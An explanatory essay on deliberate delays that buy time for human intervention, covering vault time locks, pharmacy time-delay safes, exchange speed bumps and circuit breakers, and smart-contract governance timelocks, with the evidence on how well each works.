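# Deliberate delays that buy time for people to intervene

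## What a deliberate delay is and what it needs in order to work

A deliberate delay is a wait imposed on an action that could happen at once, so that something else can happen first. Stock exchanges hold orders for a fraction of a second, banks hold suspicious transfers overnight, some laws give buyers several days to change their minds, and some software waits two days before making a change its owners have approved. Every delay has some downside, and most of the delayed actions are harmless. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on what people or programs do during it.

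### The bank-vault time lock

By the 1870s combination locks had become so good that few burglars could crack one before the bank opened, so burglars turned to kidnapping. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a collector's account, a gang would seize the banker or an employee who knew the combination, march him to the safe and threaten him until he opened it.

A time lock on a bank vault makes it useless to threaten the cashier overnight, because the cashier cannot open the vault. Clockwork inside the door, out of reach from the outside, holds a metal stop that keeps the bolts from sliding. At closing time a banker sets the clock for the hour when the door should next open. Until then, even the right combination will not open the door. At that hour the clockwork moves the stop aside and the combination works as usual.

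In *Newbury and Others v. Fowler* (1886), a patent dispute, the Circuit Court, N. D. Illinois, dated the first time locks to about 1847 and their general use to about 1870. According to Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*, bankers disliked a lock that shut them out along with the thieves, until a run of kidnappings in the late 1860s changed their minds. James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, built his version from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. He installed the first one at a bank in Morrison, Illinois, in 1874, according to *Transforming security worldwide*, Sargent and Greenleaf's timeline of its own history.

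The National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, fitted a time lock on a Tuesday in May 1875, and that Friday night eight masked men broke into the home of its cashier, Frederick Deland. *The perilous lives of Great Barrington’s 49th Regiment volunteers*, in The Berkshire Edge, prints part of a letter Deland wrote to his uncle about the robbery. The leader took Deland to the bank, where Deland worked the lock but the bolts did not move. The leader tried it himself and gave up, and the gang left with some bearer bonds from a desk. "The bank came out of it very nicely," Deland wrote, but the men had thrown him on a bed by the throat and tied up the whole household, including his sick father, who died within a month. The lock saved the money, but the robbers had not heard of it, so it could not keep them away from the house.

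In the September 1876 bank robbery at Northfield, Minnesota, belief in a delay protected the money even though no delay was running. According to OCC's *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history by the US regulator of national banks, the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, told the James gang that a time lock held the safe shut. The safe was unlocked, but by the OCC's account the robbers believed him and never tried the door. They left $15,000 behind and rode off with $26.70. The belief did not protect Heywood, whom one of the robbers shot dead.

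Anyone who designs a delay also has to decide whether the action goes ahead or stays blocked when the clock fails. Henry Newbury, whose patent was at issue in the 1886 case, had noticed that dynamite or a heavy sledgehammer against the door could shatter the clockwork. The clock would then run down and release the bolts to any burglar who had extracted the combination. He added a second stop that lay idle until the shock threw it into place, so that a broken clock left the vault shut. The Circuit Court upheld the patent, but remarked that neither side could show that its device had ever defeated a burglar. Owners also worried that a stopped clock would shut them out of their own money, so lockmakers fitted two clocks, either of which could free the bolts.

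### Time-delay safes in pharmacies

In a time-delay safe, a modern relative of the time lock, the wait begins when the pharmacist enters the correct combination. An electronic timer then keeps the door shut for a set period. Ontario's regulator requires at least five minutes for narcotics (Ontario College of Pharmacists, *Ensuring Compliance with the Time-Delayed Safes Policy*). Five minutes matters because these robberies are quick. When British Columbia brought in the safes in 2015, Vancouver's police chief told CTV News that some thieves had taken $10,000 worth of drugs in 90 seconds (*B.C. pharmacies now keeping narcotics in time-delay safes*). The province's regulator, the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, reasoned that robbers are more likely to be caught if a robbery takes longer, and it advertised the safes in newspapers and on radio and television so that robbers would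 know about them.

Robberies fell steeply afterwards. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DrugSafeBC Update* (2016) reports 39 robberies in 2014 and 41 in the eight and a half months of 2015 before the rule began. British Columbia's annual figure was down to two by 2016/17, according to the Ontario College of Pharmacists. Ontario announced its own rule in March 2023. Police figures in Global News (2024) show 49 robberies in Toronto in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 94 in 2023. Sixty of the 94 happened before about April, compared with ten by the same point in 2024. Peel Region, next to Toronto, reported a drop of 59 per cent in 2023 and a further 75 per cent in 2024, which leaves about a tenth of the 2022 level.

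The British Columbia figures are the most persuasive, since robberies were still climbing when the rule arrived. But the same rule required cameras, motion sensors and warning signs, so the fall can only be credited to all the measures together. Toronto's comparison starts from a peak. At the 2021 pace, the city would have had about fifteen robberies by April, and it recorded ten. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* reports a 70 per cent decline at the chain's Indianapolis pharmacies, and the company later gave 50 per cent for the other places where it had installed the safes. Both figures are the company's own, with no comparison stores. None of the counts would reveal robbers who had moved on to other targets. In *New safes meant to prevent drug robberies won’t stop everyone*, a Mississauga pharmacist told insauga that she knew of colleagues who had been robbed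 despite the safes, though she still thought them a good deterrent. A large effect on pharmacy robbery seems likely, but nobody has separated how much of it comes from the five-minute delay and how much from the sign on the door.

### The working parts

Both machines have the same handful of parts, though some of them are missing or left to chance.

| Part | What it is | Vault time lock | Pharmacy time-delay safe |
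|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the wait | A banker locks up for the night | A pharmacist enters the combination |
| Clock | What measures the delay window, the time between the request or announcement of an action and the moment it takes effect | Clockwork inside the door | An electronic timer |
| Notice | Word that a delay exists, or that an action is pending | A newspaper item the robbers missed | Signs at the entrances |
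| Watcher | The person or program expected to examine a pending action | None; the town wakes up | Staff, then police |
| Stop power | The ability to cancel or block the action in time | None; the robbers give up and leave | Police who arrive in time |
| Override | An authorised way to skip or shorten the wait | None | None; Ontario forbids bypass codes and keys |

Notice serves two purposes in that table. A sign on the door deters robbers before they come in, and a silent alarm alerts someone who can act on a robbery already under way. A delay can provide one kind of notice without the other. Stop power is separate from both, because a watcher who sees a pending action but can't block it can at best warn people.

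The lack of an override protects the cashier. If Deland had known a code that cancelled the timer, the gang could have forced him to reveal it. An override helps in some emergencies but exposes whoever holds it to pressure, so a designer who adds one must ask who could be forced to use it.

### Outlasting the response

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, gives the basic condition as P > D + R. The time for which a protection holds, P, must exceed the time it takes to detect an attack, D, plus the time it takes to react, R. His example is a jeweller's shop with a plate-glass window, which offers no delay, so P is zero. The alarm registers the break in about a second. Calling the police, checking the call and dispatching a car take 20 seconds each, and the car needs one to four minutes to arrive. D + R is therefore about two to five minutes, and the thieves have that long to work.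 If the jewels were in a safe that took five minutes to open, the police would arrive in time if the car was quick, but a second late if it took the full four minutes.

People who guard nuclear material use a stricter version. Aragon (2013) calls it the principle of timely detection in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia. The response must take less time than the intruder still needs after the first alarm. Suppose an intruder needs two minutes to cross a yard, four to get through a wall and five to open a container, and the guards need eight to respond. An alarm at the edge of the yard leaves eleven minutes, one at the outer face of the wall leaves nine, and one behind the wall leaves only five. The outer face of the wall is what Aragon calls the critical detection point, the last place where an alarm gives the guards enough time. Thickening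 the wall would not help a building whose only sensor is behind it, because the added delay would come before the alarm.

The same calculation applies when nobody is breaking in and the action waits openly in a queue. The delay must be long enough for the watcher to hear of the action, read it, decide and block it. Schwartau notes that getting word to the right person can take as long as 64 hours, the gap between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. A two-day delay that began that Friday evening would end on Sunday evening, before the office reopened.

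### What the time is for

People impose delays for different reasons. A cooling-off period gives someone time to reconsider a personal decision, either by making them wait before it takes effect or by letting them cancel it within a set time. A hold on a payment gives somebody else time to spot anything the payer missed.

A delay can also give the people affected a chance to leave. A timelock on a smart contract (a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain) delays an approved change for a set time, so depositors who dislike the change can withdraw first. They need notice and the ability to withdraw, but not the power to stop the change.

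The remaining purpose is to cancel someone's advantage in speed. For example, a trading venue can add a very short delay, called a speed bump, to some or all incoming orders. This can keep the fastest trader from acting on a price before others have had time to update it.

Only some of these purposes need a person to act during the wait. Reconsideration does, while detection needs a person or program to keep watch. Leaving requires that people hear of the change in time, though their software might withdraw for them. A trading speed bump works without anyone examining the order during the wait. But a review period that no one uses mostly slows things down, unless it deters wrongdoers who expect scrutiny.

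The vault lock fits this scheme awkwardly. It is closest to detection, since robbers who wanted the money would have had to hold their captives until the town was awake. But it also protects the cashier in a way no watcher does, by making him useless to the people threatening him.

### Silent consent and approval gates

Suppose a thief presents a forged cheque on a company's account, and nobody at the company checks its banking screen that day. Whether the bank pays depends on what it does when the company doesn't respond, and Chase's *Fraud protection services* page describes two services that handle this differently. Under Positive Pay, the company uploads details of the cheques it has written, and the bank compares them with the cheques that come in. The forged cheque does not match, so the bank lists it as an exception and returns it unpaid if the company has not decided by the cutoff.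 For that cheque, the service is an approval gate, meaning that a pending action does not go ahead until someone approves it. Under Reverse Positive Pay, the company sets an amount and gets a list of all cheques at or above it to review, and the bank pays any that the company has not reviewed by the cutoff. This is silent consent, meaning that a pending action goes ahead unless someone objects in time. A forged cheque below the chosen amount never appears on the company's list.

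Chase's demonstration screen shows nineteen cheques with a 4 p.m. cutoff. If the office closes early and nobody has reviewed them, the bank returns the ten that need approval and pays the nine that go through unless someone objects.

Silent consent depends heavily on notice. Huntington's *Reverse Positive Pay user guide*, from another US bank, gives customers from 8:30 in the morning until 3:00 in the afternoon to review cheques. It recommends an alert when cheques are ready, offers a reminder before the cutoff to anyone who has not reviewed them, and warns that failing to review could cost the customer money. Under an approval gate, if a clerk mistypes a cheque number and nobody corrects it, the bank returns a good cheque to an honest supplier. The supplier will complain, though, and the company will learn that no one is reviewing the cheques, whereas under silent consent nobody complains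 until a thief has been paid.

The default can depend on which mistake would do more harm. According to one bank's help page, *What if I miss the cutoff time for Positive Pay*, when a customer misses the deadline, the bank returns unreviewed cheques and electronic debits, which take money out of the account, but lets unreviewed credits through.

### Halts, caps and second signatures

A fixed delay applies the same wait to every action of a given kind, whether or not it looks suspicious. An exchange that suspends trading after a steep fall in prices instead waits for a sign of trouble. Such a halt does not interrupt trading on ordinary days, but it fails if the trouble does not produce the expected sign.

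A rate cap, such as the daily limit on a cash machine, limits how many actions, or how much data or money, can pass in a given time. It lets the first bad action through but limits the total loss. With a cap of c per minute, the loss before anyone intervenes cannot exceed c × (D + R). In Schwartau's example, a computer network takes nine minutes and ten seconds to detect an attack and react to it. With a cap of $1,000 a minute, a thief could take at most about $9,200 before the defenders stopped him.

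A second signature, or two-person rule, requires at least two people to authorise an action but sets no waiting time. Sargent patented one for safes in 1868, five years before his time lock. The patent, quoted in the Hagley Museum's catalogue, describes two locks with separate combinations, so that two holders must come together to move the bolts, and gives the kidnapping of a lone keyholder as the reason. Two people already in the room can satisfy the rule in seconds. A large enough gang could also kidnap both holders, and eight men came for Deland, but a time lock would not open any sooner however many people they held.

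With any of these devices, it matters when the added time prevents harm and whether the delay lasts once people have to live with it. The pharmacy safes give some reason to doubt that it lasts. When the Ontario College of Pharmacists investigated pharmacies that were breaking its policy, it often found several violations at once, such as timers set below five minutes, override codes in use, safe doors left open and narcotics kept in drawers. Some managers had signed declarations that a compliant safe was in place when it was not.

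## Exchange speed bumps and trading halts

The US exchange IEX sends every incoming order through 38 miles of optical fibre, which adds a delay of 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond, that traders cannot shorten. This gives a program time to correct a price. Exchanges also stop trading altogether, for minutes or for the rest of the day, when prices fall steeply, which gives people time to decide whether they still want to sell.

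### Stale quotes

The same share trades on many exchanges at once. On each, firms called market makers post quotes, which are standing offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread. When the price moves on one exchange, the quotes on the others are out of date, or stale, until the market makers replace them. News of a price change takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to pass between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a federal appeals ruling on IEX's delay.

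In that interval a trader with quicker equipment can buy at the old price and sell at the new one, a practice known as latency arbitrage. Market makers who expect to lose money this way widen their spreads or offer fewer shares, so ordinary investors pay too. The court cites a British regulator's estimate that latency arbitrage costs about $5 billion a year in one part of the world's markets. It also cites a market maker that spends at least $10 million a year to reduce such losses and still has them. Economists call the loss from trading with someone better informed "adverse selection", and most studies of speed bumps are designed to measure it.

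### One order through the coil

IEX opened as a private trading venue in 2013 and became an exchange in June 2016. Orders enter its system at Secaucus, New Jersey, and travel through the coil of fibre to the computers that match buyers with sellers, three miles away in Weehawken.

Suppose a pension fund has an order on IEX to buy shares at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices in the country. This is a pegged order, so IEX moves its price whenever the national prices move. The best prices are $10.00 and $10.02, so the fund's order stands at $10.01. Then both prices drop by two cents, and the midpoint becomes $9.99. A fast trader who could still sell to the fund at $10.01 and buy back elsewhere at $10.00 would make a cent a share. The timeline assumes that the trader's order takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX.

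| Microseconds after the price moves | The fast trader's order | The fund's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The trader's computer sees the fall and sends an order to sell at $10.01 | Stands at $10.01 |
| 200 | Reaches Secaucus and enters the coil | Still at $10.01; without the coil, the sale would happen now |
| 300 | In the coil | IEX lowers it to $9.99 |
| 550 | Leaves the coil and finds no buyer at $10.01 | Stands at $9.99 |

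The method works because IEX's price data from other exchanges does not pass through the coil. According to Peng, Guo and Meng's *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection*, IEX needs about 300 microseconds to learn of a price change and reprice its pegged orders, and it added 50 to be safe. Even an order that reached Secaucus instantly would leave the coil about 50 microseconds after the repricing. In Schwartau's condition P > D + R, P is 350 microseconds and D + R is about 300.

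The watcher here is IEX's pricing program, which doesn't need to block the trader's order because it can move the fund's order out of the way. The 350-microsecond delay is too short for a person to do this job. *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, a letter that IEX co-founder Bollerman wrote while the exchange was seeking its licence, puts the delay at a thousandth of the time it takes to blink. Someone who needs a quarter of a second to react would need a delay about 700 times as long.

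Bollerman says the coil also protects orders that IEX passes on to other exchanges. Without it, fast traders who saw such an order trade in one place could beat it to the next. IEX had found that it could buy or sell only about 84 of every 100 shares quoted on the New York Stock Exchange. After it switched to a connection there that was roughly 200 to 400 microseconds faster, the figure rose to 97. Bollerman was trying to win a licence, but the figures do show how much a difference of that size can matter.

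The fixed delay did not stop every loss. Peng and colleagues report that the share of IEX's midpoint orders that traded just before the price moved against them rose from 3 per cent in January 2014 to 11 per cent in July. Prices change on some exchanges before others, so a trader who sees quotes disappearing from one exchange after another can guess the next national price, but IEX cannot reprice its orders until that price changes. IEX therefore added a program that counts how many exchanges still show the best price and forecasts whether it is about to change. By 2017, when the program forecast a change, IEX restricted trading in some pegged orders for two milliseconds or until the price moved. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let IEX extend similar protection to orders that it displays publicly, partly because many market makers had not bought the expensive connections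 that the fastest traders use.

### Delays for everyone and delays for some

If a delay held up every message equally, including a market maker's instruction to cancel a stale quote, the market maker would still be racing traders trying to hit that quote. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), a laboratory experiment by Khapko and Zoican, supports this. Participants spent about 20 per cent less on faster trading when market makers could cancel without waiting, but no less when the delay applied to everyone.

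Bollerman described IEX as having "only one lane". That is true of its customers, who all face the same delay, but IEX's own repricing program is not delayed. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023), a review of the research, therefore classifies the delay as asymmetric.

| Exchange | Start | Delay | What waits | What does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, Canada | March 2015 | 3 to 9 milliseconds | High-speed traders' orders that take existing quotes | Other orders |
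| TSX Alpha, Canada | September 2015 | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random | Nearly all incoming orders | Large standing quotes whose owners pay a higher fee |
| IEX, United States | June 2016, as an exchange | 350 microseconds | All incoming orders | IEX's repricing of pegged orders |
| Eurex, Germany | June 2019 | 1 or 3 milliseconds | Orders that take existing quotes | New quotes and cancellations |

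Eurex first applied its delay to options on single French and German shares. Many of the French options also trade on Euronext, a rival without a speed bump, so the French markets regulator could compare the two. Aramian and Comerton-Forde report that the regulator found that spreads narrowed on both exchanges and more contracts were on offer at the best prices. The improvement on Euronext contradicts the theory that fast traders would crowd into the exchange without a delay and make trading there worse. They may have moved there and competed spreads down. For options traded only on Eurex, the quoted spread narrowed but the cost traders actually paid did not change significantly. The regulator cautioned that the effect on Euronext needed confirming over time.

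A venue can also stop fast traders from taking quotes at all. In 2016 Aquis, a European exchange, barred firms that trade with their own money from taking existing quotes, a ban that Aramian and Comerton-Forde liken to an infinite delay. One study found that spreads on Aquis fell by 11 per cent and that the ban did not harm other exchanges.

### Better on IEX, worse on Alpha

When IEX became an exchange, it introduced exchange trading in alphabetical order of stock symbol, so for a time only some stocks had switched. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), Hu, who worked at the SEC, compared changes in these stocks with changes in the rest. Trading costs fell on average, with larger drops in stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection also fell. The results on how quickly prices absorb news were mixed. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says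 IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) reports a further check from an early version of the paper. In 28 symbols where IEX's old trading system went dark, neither costs nor the quality of prices changed.

The alphabetical order helps the study because a company's symbol should have little to do with how its shares were about to trade. But the coil was already running in 2013, and what IEX gained in 2016 was a protected quote, meaning others had to respect its price when it was the best in the country. Hu therefore measured the effect of a delayed venue joining the main market, which is a little different from the effect of adding a delay to a venue that had none.

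In *The Value of a Millisecond*, Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) studied TSX Alpha, which added a delay on 21 September 2015. Traders could pay to enter and cancel standing quotes without waiting if the quotes were large enough, usually at least 500 shares. The study covers 232 Canadian stocks over the six months before the change and the six months after.

Suppose an institution wants more shares than any one exchange is offering, so its software sends orders to all of them at once. The orders trade immediately on the other exchanges while the one sent to Alpha waits. A fast market maker on Alpha sees those trades, infers that a large buyer is at work, and cancels its offer before the waiting order arrives. Before the change, such buyers could reach 85 per cent of the shares quoted on Alpha at the best price, and afterwards they could reach 34 per cent.

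Small orders that go only to Alpha give no such warning, and market makers were happy to trade with them. These orders rose from 18 to 46 per cent of Alpha's trading, while large orders spread over several exchanges fell from 46 to 23 per cent. Market makers' earnings on Alpha, measured 20 seconds after each trade, rose by 1.23 cents a share. Other exchanges were left with more of the large orders, and adverse selection there rose by 0.21 to 0.31 cents. In a September 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues estimated that spreads across the whole market rose by about 0.2 cents. The rise was 0.3 to 0.45 cents in stocks whose price a single order can easily move, and spreads in other stocks did not change.

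On the same day, Alpha also began paying traders who take quotes and charging those who post them, and it lost its protected status. Chen and colleagues therefore compared it with CX-2, a Canadian exchange with almost the same fees and no delay. Market makers earned about the same on both exchanges when Alpha had no exempt quotes, but when it did, they did much better on Alpha and cancelled far more of what they had offered. This is good evidence that the delay, together with the paid exemption, caused what happened on Alpha itself.

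The effect on the whole market is less certain. The evidence for it is a before-and-after comparison, with matched US stocks as a check. A later study by Anderson and others found costs across the Canadian market unchanged or slightly lower. Aramian and Comerton-Forde, who summarise that study in their review, also note that IEX and Alpha were both small, so any market-wide effect is hard to detect.

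The IEX and Alpha designs differ in ways that could produce opposite results. On IEX, the exchange's own program uses the delay, and it can only move a pegged order to the current national price or briefly hold back some trades when it forecasts a price change. On Alpha, the fastest market makers used the delay, and they could choose which buyers to avoid. Slower market makers on Alpha did worse than those on CX-2. Chen and colleagues, however, regard the two exemptions as similar and put more weight on Alpha's random delay. A broker can allow for IEX's fixed delay by sending its order there 350 microseconds before the others, so that they all arrive together, but can't do this on Alpha, where the delay might be anywhere from one to three milliseconds.

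Regulators also treated the designs differently. US rules protect only quotes that traders can reach immediately. When the SEC approved IEX in June 2016, it interpreted "immediate" to allow a trivial delay, and its staff set the limit at one millisecond. Ontario's regulator approved Alpha's longer, random delay only on the condition that the exchange give up its protected status.

### Options, and the 2026 ruling

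IEX has since extended its delay to options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list around 11,000 shares and 1.5 million options, so one change in a share price can leave a market maker with thousands of stale quotes. Market makers on IEX Options can let a program cancel or reprice their quotes when it detects that other exchanges' prices are about to move.

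Citadel Securities, which handles almost a third of US trading in options on shares, sued to overturn the SEC's approval, arguing in part that the program would disturb too much ordinary trading. IEX had shown that the program would be active for less than 0.001 per cent of the trading day on average, and up to 0.2 per cent for certain options. Citadel replied that the share of orders mattered more than the share of time, because everyone might be trading in those moments. On IEX's stock exchange, 24 per cent of trading had taken place in the 0.007 per cent of the day when a similar program detected prices out of line.

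The Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026. It noted that few firms can aim an order at a particular microsecond, and that Citadel had offered no evidence that ordinary investors' orders cluster in those moments. The court applied a lenient test, whether the SEC had been reasonable, and it had no trading data to examine because the exchange had not opened. Letters from five market makers supplied much of the evidence that the problem existed in options.

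IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to the Options Clearing Corporation (OCC, 2026). IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* set out a six-stage rollout ending on 30 October. Because this start was also staggered, someone may be able to repeat Hu's comparison. IEX's stock exchange had by then grown to just over 4 per cent of all US share trading, though whether other venues will want such delays is a question about competition.

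### Halts long enough for people

Peng and colleagues note that under an older US system for linking exchanges, a market maker who received an order from another exchange had up to 30 seconds to respond or cancel the quote. That was enough time for a person to act, but software now does this work, and delays meant for people come only when prices move sharply.

US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. The present rules date from 2013 and compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies, with the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m., as the market closes at 4 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day at any hour. During a halt, investors can read the news, find cash to repay lenders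 and send in orders for the reopening. Nobody can order prices to stop falling, so a halt works only if buyers come forward.

The exchanges use narrower limits for single stocks. A large company's shares may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider limits in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. If the best quote stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

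These limits came out of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. According to the joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. Selling pressure eased, buyers appeared, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. The pause was too short for people to deliberate, but long enough to break a chain of programs reacting to one another.

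Pausing stocks one at a time causes trouble when many fall at once. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses on 24 August 2015 in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. Because many of the underlying shares were paused or had not yet started trading, traders could not work out what the funds were worth, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

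The market-wide halt was first triggered under the present rules in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 hit the 7 per cent threshold on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. It closed down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent on those days and never reached the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and the SEC made the rules permanent in 2022. But the group was judging its own members' system, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without the halts. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, the index fell 6 per cent, one percentage point short of triggering another halt.

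### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. It was tied to the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5 per cent move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 per cent soon after lunch. About seven minutes after trading resumed, its loss reached 7 per cent and the market closed. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the rule had a "magnet effect". He said that as the index neared a threshold, some investors sold early to get out before the halt, and their selling pushed the index down to it.

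The narrow gap between the thresholds made this worse. Investors came back from the first halt knowing that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The first two US thresholds are six points apart, and the second triggers only another 15-minute halt.

### How a halt can attract prices

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (a different team from the one that studied Alpha) set out a theory of the magnet effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model has two groups of investors, neither of which panics. Both have the same information, but one is more optimistic about how company earnings will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to hold more shares.

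While the market is open, optimists can manage their debt by selling a few shares each time the price slips. During a halt nobody can sell, and the shares might lose any amount of value before trading resumes, which could ruin an investor who still owed money. So optimists must sell shares to pessimists to pay off all their loans by the time the halt begins. The price at the halt has to fall to what the pessimists think the shares are worth, however few pessimists there are.

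Suppose that optimists value a share at $100, pessimists value it at $90, and the pessimists own a tenth of the wealth. In a market that never closes, the price is the average of the two valuations weighted by wealth, or about $99. At a halt, the price is the pessimists' $90. Traders foresee this, so as the market nears the threshold for a halt, the optimists start reducing their borrowing early and the price begins to fall. Bad news then lowers the price both because earnings look worse and because a halt has become more likely. Prices become more volatile, and the market falls to the threshold more often than it would if there were no halt. The distortion is greatest when pessimists own a small share of the wealth, because the price then has furthest to fall.

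The model includes the drawbacks of a halt but omits most of its intended benefits. It has no faulty programs and no buyers who need ten minutes to find the money, so a pause can do little good in it. The model is also hard to test against real markets because the magnet effect takes time to build. On three of the four days when trading halted in March 2020, the S&P 500 reached the threshold within about five minutes of the opening, and on one of those three within seconds.

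The Chinese case fits the theory better, but other things were also pushing prices down that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. After the regulator dropped the breaker, Shanghai's main index still lost more than 5 per cent on 11 January and more than 6 per cent on 26 January. Neither fall reached 7 per cent, but two days are too few to show that the missing breaker was the reason.

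## Timelocks in smart-contract governance

A timelock delays a change to a smart contract's rules. Depositors can still withdraw their money during the delay, whereas investors cannot sell during a trading halt.

A smart contract runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. Its code often gives one account special powers, such as setting an interest rate or replacing part of the program. At first the developers usually hold the key to that account, so a dishonest developer or a thief who steals the key may be able to take everything. Many projects later transfer these powers to token holders, who get one vote per token. That removes the single key, but anyone who gathers enough tokens can then pass a harmful change, as an attacker did with borrowed money at a project called Beanstalk in 2022. A timelock can restrain both keyholders and voters, because neither can skip the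 delay it imposes.

### Queue, wait, execute or cancel

Compound, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that takes deposits and lends them out, built a timelock that many other projects have copied. According to Compound's documentation, anyone with 25,000 votes can propose a change. A two-day review period follows, then three days of voting. If a majority votes for the change, with at least 400,000 votes in favour, it waits in the timelock for two more days, so every change takes at least a week.

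*Compound V2*, a walkthrough of the code, and a copy of the timelock that ryanmmmmm (2021) posted on GitHub under the title *timelock* show the steps:

1. **Queue.** After a successful vote, anyone can tell the voting contract to send the change to the timelock. The timelock requires an earliest execution time at least one full delay away. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the change and its execution time, and marks that fingerprint as queued. It also publishes the details on the blockchain.
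2. **Wait.** The timelock rejects any attempt to execute the change early.
3. **Execute.** Once the time has come, anyone can trigger the change through the voting contract. The timelock recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it is in the queue. It also checks that no more than 14 days, the grace period, have passed since the earliest execution time. If so, it removes the fingerprint and makes the change.
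4. **Cancel.** At any point before execution, an authorised person can have the fingerprint removed, and step 3 will then fail.

With a two-day delay, a change that someone queues at noon on 1 March can take effect at any time between noon on 3 March and noon on 17 March. After that it expires, and its supporters would need another vote. Without an expiry date, someone could put the change into effect years later, when nobody was watching for it.

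The fingerprint prevents anyone from swapping in a different action during the wait. If someone queued a harmless interest-rate change and then tried to execute a transfer of all the deposits, the transfer would have a different fingerprint, which the timelock would not find in its queue.

Compound gave the timelock, rather than the voting contract, special powers over the rest of the system. The voting contract can only queue, execute and cancel actions in the timelock, so a successful vote cannot bypass the delay. This also let Compound replace its voting contract without changing the timelock or the contracts it controls.

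### Who may do what

OpenZeppelin's *Governance* describes the roles in TimelockController, its reusable timelock contract. Each job belongs to a separate role, and the project using the contract decides which accounts hold each role.

| Power | Compound | OpenZeppelin's TimelockController |
|---|---|---|
| Queue a change | Anyone, after a successful vote | Proposers |
| Execute it after the wait | Anyone | Executors, or anyone if the project opens the role |
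| Cancel it | Its proposer, or in general anyone if the proposer's votes have fallen below 25,000 | Cancellers; the initial proposers also receive this role |
| Decide who holds these powers | The timelock, through its own queue | Administrators: the timelock itself and, optionally, one outside account during set-up |

The risk of letting anyone execute a change is limited, because an executor can only trigger a change that a proposer has queued and whose delay has passed. Open execution also prevents a single absent or unwilling executor from blocking an approved change.

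If a project has token voting, its voting contract should normally be the only proposer, because any other account with that role could queue a change that nobody had voted for. A second proposer provides a backup if the first becomes unavailable. But proposers can usually cancel queued changes too, so one that turns hostile could cancel every attempt to remove it.

OpenZeppelin warns that an extra canceller could block everything the voters approve. But without one, depositors who find a malicious change in the queue may have no way to stop it. A project's choice between these risks depends on whether it trusts its voters more than the people who would hold the power to cancel.

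The outside administrator is a convenience that lets developers assign roles immediately while they set up the system. OpenZeppelin advises it to give up its role afterwards. An administrator that stayed on could make itself a proposer without warning, and could then propose changes without a vote, though they would still have to wait out the delay.

### Changing the delay

A delay is useless if the people it restrains can switch it off. Suppose a thief steals the key that controls a timelock with a 30-day delay. If that key can set the delay to zero at once, the thief can do that and then immediately empty the contract.

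Compound's timelock accepts a new delay only from itself, and it can send itself that instruction only by executing a change from its queue. A proposal to shorten the delay must therefore wait out the current one first. OpenZeppelin's code has the same rule. Compound's code also fixes a minimum delay of two days and a maximum of 30, which a vote cannot override.

Under this rule, a thief cannot steal sooner by shortening the delay first. If the current delay is D and the new one is d, the thief waits D for the shorter delay to take effect and then d for the theft, a total of D + d. Queueing the theft directly takes only D. For example, if the thief first cuts the delay from 30 days to two, the theft takes 32 days instead of 30.

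A patient thief might still choose to shorten the delay first, because the theft itself would then be visible for two days rather than 30. A proposal to shorten a delay can look routine, but it may be the only early warning depositors get. The minimum delay guarantees them at least two days to spot whatever follows. Changes already in the queue keep their original dates.

### What depositors can do in two days

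A depositor who learns of a pending change can read it, object to it or leave.

Reading the queue takes some skill. It might show an instruction to adopt a new interest-rate model, followed by the address of the program that contains it. To find out what borrowers would pay, someone has to look up the program and read its code. In April 2021, a proposal on Tally (2021), a site for following token votes, sought to lengthen Compound's review period before voting from a single block, which takes seconds, to two days. It cited repeated requests for time to check new code for errors. Checking the code before the vote is more useful than checking it afterward, because voters can still reject the change.

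After a vote at Compound, an objector can do little except persuade the proposer to cancel. A depositor who owns no voting tokens never had a say. Compound calls this form of silent consent "time-delayed, opt-out".

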